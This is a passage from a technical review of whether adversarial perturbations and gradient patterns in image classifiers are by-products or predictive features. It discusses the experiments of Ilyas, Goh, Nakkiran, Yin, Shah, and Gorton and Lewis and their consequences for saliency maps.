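A non-robust feature meets the condition on the left but not the one on the right. An example is the diffuse detector from the previous section, which added up weak signals from 10,000 pixels.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues

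1. trained an ordinary ResNet-50;
2. chose a target class for every training image, either at random or by moving each class to the next one on the list;
3. perturbed the image with 100 small gradient steps until the network tended to assign it to the target class;
4. replaced the image's label with the target class;
5. trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels;
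6. tested the new network on normal images with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, enough to change each pixel value by about two brightness levels if spread evenly. When the target is the next class on the list, every training picture that looks like a bird is labeled "cat", and every one that looks like a cat is labeled "deer". A network that learned what people see in these pictures would get almost every test image wrong.

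| Images used for training | CIFAR-10 test accuracy, % | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The network in the bottom row got 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned to recognize cats from almost invisible changes to pictures of birds. It did about as well (44%) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately.

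Other networks could also learn from the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on the images made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. This suggests that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that impose an assumption about what an explanation should look like, such as feature visualization and SmoothGrad, hide features that are predictive for ordinary networks. They also argue that a network's explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features.

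The experiment supports most of this. It shows that a gradient can contain patterns that predict the class in photographs, and the original network must respond to these patterns, since they changed its output. It doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy on normal photographs depends on them, or that they are the same patterns a particular regularizer removes. Adversarial patterns are also not always meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would assign to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

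### Leakage, contamination and bugs

The online journal Distill published a discussion of the experiment in August 2019. One concern was that the new network might have learned from faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Suppose a coarse feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" are half cats, at +1 or a little more, and half dogs, at about −0.9. The feature's average is therefore slightly above zero for images labelled "cat" and slightly below zero for images labelled "dog". A network could learn the correct rule from this small difference.

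Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on the random-target images using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that seems to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The correct total is 63.3%, so these visible features account for about a quarter of the improvement over guessing, and non-linear ones might account for more.

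On the next-class images, the same method gave only 6.8% accuracy, worse than guessing. There, the coarse feature is still about +0.9 for a cat labelled "dog", so any network that relies on it learns the wrong rule. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the higher accuracy on the other set.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised another concern, that a useful feature can be non-robust because of a part that carries no information. For example, let *f* = *c* + *n*, where *c* is a coarse signal that always equals the label and *n* is a fine pattern unrelated to the label. If a small perturbation can shift *n* by 3, *f* meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, but the fine pattern in its gradient is an artifact in the ordinary sense.

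The next-class experiment can distinguish this case too. The perturbation would change only *n*, so a new network could learn either *n*, which doesn't help classify normal images, or *c*, which now goes with the wrong label. Either way, it would fail on normal images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*. The argument rules out contamination as the whole explanation, but a gradient may still contain some useless patterns as well as useful ones.

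Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that useless patterns do exist. He looked for perturbations that fool one network *f* but not ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, which differed only in their random starting weights. With *t* for the target class and *y* for the correct one, he minimized

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

He then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The table includes two results from Ilyas and colleagues, who also made perturbations with an adversarially trained network. "Next class" is the share of normal test images that the new network assigns to the class after the correct one, which is the class it would choose if it had learned from what people see in the images.

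| Perturbations | Budget | Transfer to another network, % | New network: correct class, % | New network: next class, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | ℓ2, 0.5 | – | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust network | ℓ2, 0.5 | – | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| Nakkiran, usual attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran, attack on one network only | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
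| Nakkiran, usual attack | ℓ2, 2.5 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran, attack on one network only | ℓ2, 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's specially constructed perturbations fooled the network they were designed against about 99% of the time, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about real images. These perturbations change the output without carrying information about the class, which matches the by-product reading.

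The way Nakkiran constructed the perturbed images may exaggerate the contrast. The sum in his formula also rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident in the correct class. The perturbed images may therefore contain extra evidence for that class, which would help a new network learn the wrong association. A perturbation that did not change the ten networks' outputs would be a cleaner test.

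Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. The images were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorized nearly all 10,000 images, shifts of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Memorizing wrong labels is thus enough to make a network fragile, even when the images contain no non-robust features.

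In their response, Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the "bugs" would not remove the vulnerability. They also point out that when perturbations failed to transfer, networks trained on them did not learn useful features, which fits their account of transfer.

Ilyas and colleagues' claim that networks can prefer non-robust features to visible ones depends on the attack. In the table, the network trained on their images chose the correct class far more often than the next class, but with Nakkiran's usual ℓ∞ attack, it chose the next class more often.

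Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying a network's features is what they mean by learning them, and that a new network learns nothing from Nakkiran's images, even though those also agree with the old network's labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and reserves "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

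### High frequencies in photographs

None of these experiments sorted the patterns by frequency, so they don't show that fine detail in particular is useful. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues checked this by training and testing ImageNet classifiers on filtered photographs. Accuracy was still above 50% when they removed the low frequencies, which left images that looked almost blank, and above 30% when they removed the high frequencies until only blobs of colour remained.

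Fine detail in photographs therefore contains a lot of information about the class. But those networks had only fine detail to learn from, and a network trained on complete photographs might make little use of it. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight CIFAR-10 images on which a normally trained ResNet18 depended on fine detail. The network classified the original images and their high-frequency parts correctly, but not their low-frequency parts, which looked almost the same as the originals to a person. Wang and colleagues chose these images as illustrations, so the images show that the dependence occurs but not that it is common.

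Their other results suggest that coarse content matters more. They trained networks on images containing only one part of the frequency range and tested them on complete images. The cut-off is measured in cycles per image, and a row of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 cycles.

| Cut-off | Accuracy after training on frequencies below it, % | Accuracy after training on frequencies above it, % |
|---|---|---|
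| 4 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 12.8 |

Accuracy in the right-hand column is close to chance, which seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Yin and colleagues tested their networks on filtered photographs, while Wang and colleagues gave theirs coarse content that was absent from training. The low accuracy may mean that the coarse content disrupted the networks' predictions, rather than that they had learned nothing from the fine detail.

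Yin and colleagues also measured which frequencies affect a network's predictions by adding one wave at a time to test images and recording the error rate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to the high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. Sensitivity to a frequency doesn't establish that the network uses it, because a wave can disrupt a prediction even if the network gets no useful information from it.

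Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, took the Fourier transform of the input gradient and found that the frequencies to which a network was sensitive depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. This result is mixed because pooling artifacts should vary with the architecture, while fine patterns that networks learn from photographs should vary with the dataset.

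Frequency alone can't show whether a removed pattern is an artifact or a feature the network uses, since many different patterns share the same frequencies. For example, Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise whose frequency content matched that of artificial fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

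### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

Even if a gradient contains useful patterns, a saliency map may not show where they are. Most maps rank pixels by the size of the gradient, on the assumption that a larger gradient means a more important pixel. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption by making two versions of a dataset. One kept only the *k*% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image and set the rest to zero. The other kept the *k*% with the smallest. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the accuracies:

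$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with top } k\% \;-\; \text{accuracy with bottom } k\%$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever *k* was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. For adversarially trained ResNets, the score was mostly positive and grew with the training budget. Results were less extreme for simpler networks. An ordinary two-hidden-layer network had a positive score on photographs of house numbers and a score near zero on Fashion-MNIST.

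This is compatible with the finding that ordinary gradients contain predictive patterns. An adversarial perturbation uses the sign and size of the change at every pixel, and the predictive information may lie in how thousands of small changes combine. The ranking may lose this information because it discards the signs and keeps only some of the pixels. A new network can therefore learn about cats from gradients that are a poor guide to which pixels of a photograph matter.

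DiffROAR also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. If the kept pixels trace an outline, the new network might recognize the object from the shape of the mask. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determines the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed square pattern unrelated to the class.

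Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were not relying on it. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

This seems to happen because the digit appears in the other position in other images. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, which is unrelated to the leakage Goh measured. In a simple example, one of five positions contains the label, +1 or −1, and the others contain 0. A network that adds the five values is always right, but its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) wherever the label is. For a simplified dataset of this kind, Shah and colleagues prove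 that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the same flaw even when it separates the classes as clearly as possible.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, the budget Shah and colleagues used for a similar dataset, an attacker can lower the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and so reverse the answer. A second network, which ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 and moves all other values 0.35 closer to zero, outputs 0.65 without an attack and at least 0.30 with one. This network's gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for an image with the label in the first position. Adversarial training favours the second network, and so also produces the cleaner gradient map.

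These results make it harder to classify the removed patterns as either artifacts or features. Drawing a digit where the square pattern appears would change the output, so the gradient there is not noise from pooling. But nothing in that part of the image contributed to the decision. The highlighting is therefore an error only if the reader wants to know what produced the prediction, rather than what could change it.

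### Several features in the same units

A more recent account tries to explain adversarial examples by how a network stores its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that represent more features than they have units. They do this by representing each feature as a direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping. This arrangement, called superposition, works because only a few features are active in any one input.

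An attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose that 50 other features each have a dot product of 0.1 with the direction for "dog's ear". If a photograph fully activates two of them, the apparent dog's-ear signal is 0.2, which the network can cancel with a constant of −0.2. If an attacker raises all 50 by 0.1, the signal is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is too large for the constant to cancel. The perturbation would look like noise to a person because it contains a little of 50 unrelated things.

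In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this account on networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. As the features became rarer in the training data, the networks packed more of them into each unit and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per unit. In a detailed comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one.

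The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody knows exactly which features a ResNet represents. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one. They see this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network represents fewer features. A network with 50 features in 50 units should be easier to reconstruct than one with 100 features in 100 units, even though neither has superposition.

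They also found that attacks activate more autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. Interference would produce such a rise, but so would an image containing features of both the original and the target class.

*Toy Models of Superposition* is tentative about how far the explanation applies to real networks, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't measure how much superposition contributes in those networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar account, also using toy models.

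If networks store features in superposition, the removed patterns could be something between artifacts and features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbed images can teach a new network because the perturbations mix features that are useful individually, although the mixture itself is an accident of how the original network packed them together. This would explain the next-class experiment only if different networks pack their features in similar ways, which results from toy networks suggest but don't establish. If this account is right, a fine pattern in the gradient of the "dog" logit could consist of real features that have nothing to do with dogs. Removing it would make the picture represent dogs better, but it would also make the picture a less accurate guide to what raises the logit.

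### A robust model explains itself

Using a robust model to get a clean explanation avoids filtering, but the explanation is then evidence about the robust model rather than the original network. It applies to the original only if both networks rely on the same features, and having the same architecture and training photographs doesn't guarantee that.

On BlockMNIST, substituting the robust network's map for the ordinary network's would work, because both kinds of network used the digit and the robust network's map showed this more clearly. The substitution would fail if the ordinary network used a diffuse pattern that adversarial training had removed. The robust network's map alone would not show which case applies.

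Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much the representations of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can differ. They rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image from its representation in each network, using the method described in the previous section and starting from an unrelated image. They then trained a new network on each of the two rebuilt sets in the ordinary way.

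| Training images | Accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2, 0.25), % |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3 | 4.5 |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network's representation | 87.7 | 0.8 |
| Rebuilt from the robust network's representation | 85.4 | 48.2 |

Both sets contained enough information to classify most images, but only the set from the robust network produced a fairly robust classifier. The representations must therefore have preserved different information. Similarly, in the earlier table, a new network learned about real images from perturbations made with an ordinary network but not from those made with a robust one.

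The networks also differ in which images they classify correctly. Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary network classified 95.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and their robust one 90.8%, so on at least 4.4% of the images the ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong. A map from the robust network can't explain those correct answers. The difference in accuracy can be much larger on altered images. Yin and colleagues cite a case in which adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely altered contrast.

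The difference may be smaller in the early layers. In their response, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's activations, relative to the typical distance between the activations of two images. By this measure, the first few layers of the ordinary networks VGG16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of a robust ResNet-50, although layers with similar robustness may still detect different things.

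A robust model's explanation is best treated as a hypothesis about the original network. If the robust model highlights a dog's ear, one can cover the ear and see whether the original network's dog logit falls. A large fall would show that the original network also uses that part of the image, but not whether it uses the ear's shape or the fine texture of the fur, because the cover hides both.

### Tests that separate the readings

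Several tests can help distinguish by-products from features the network uses, but each can mislead on its own. A checkerboard caused by striding may appear in every network with the same layers, so a pattern that transfers between networks isn't necessarily useful. A new network can also learn something from a pattern that has little influence on the original network's decisions. Filtering a photograph makes it unlike the training images, which can lower accuracy even if the network never used the missing detail.

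The tests would be most informative if applied to the part of the gradient that a method removes. For a gradient filter such as FORGrad, one could build perturbations only from the frequencies it discards, repeat the next-class experiment with them, and test the new network on normal images. High accuracy would show that the filter discards predictive features. If accuracy stayed near chance or below, and the perturbations still changed the original network's output, the discarded part would more likely be a by-product.

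| Test | Expected of a by-product | Expected of a feature the network uses | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pattern appear in an untrained network? | Yes, if the architecture causes it | No, if the network learned it from photographs | High frequencies built up in the gradient of an untrained ResNet50 much as in a trained one |
| Does it affect other networks? | No, if it depends on one set of weights; possibly, if it comes from shared architecture | Usually yes | The usual perturbations transferred in 52% to 83% of cases, and those that Nakkiran aimed at one network in 1% to 2% |
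| Does it teach a new network about normal images? | No | Yes | Accuracy was 43.7% in the next-class experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, but under 3% with the perturbations that Nakkiran aimed at one network |
| Does accuracy on natural images fall when a filter removes it? | No, apart from the effect of unfamiliar images | Yes, unless other features can replace it | Wang and colleagues show eight selected images on which the prediction became wrong; Yin and colleagues show that fine detail is informative, but not how much a normally trained network needs it |
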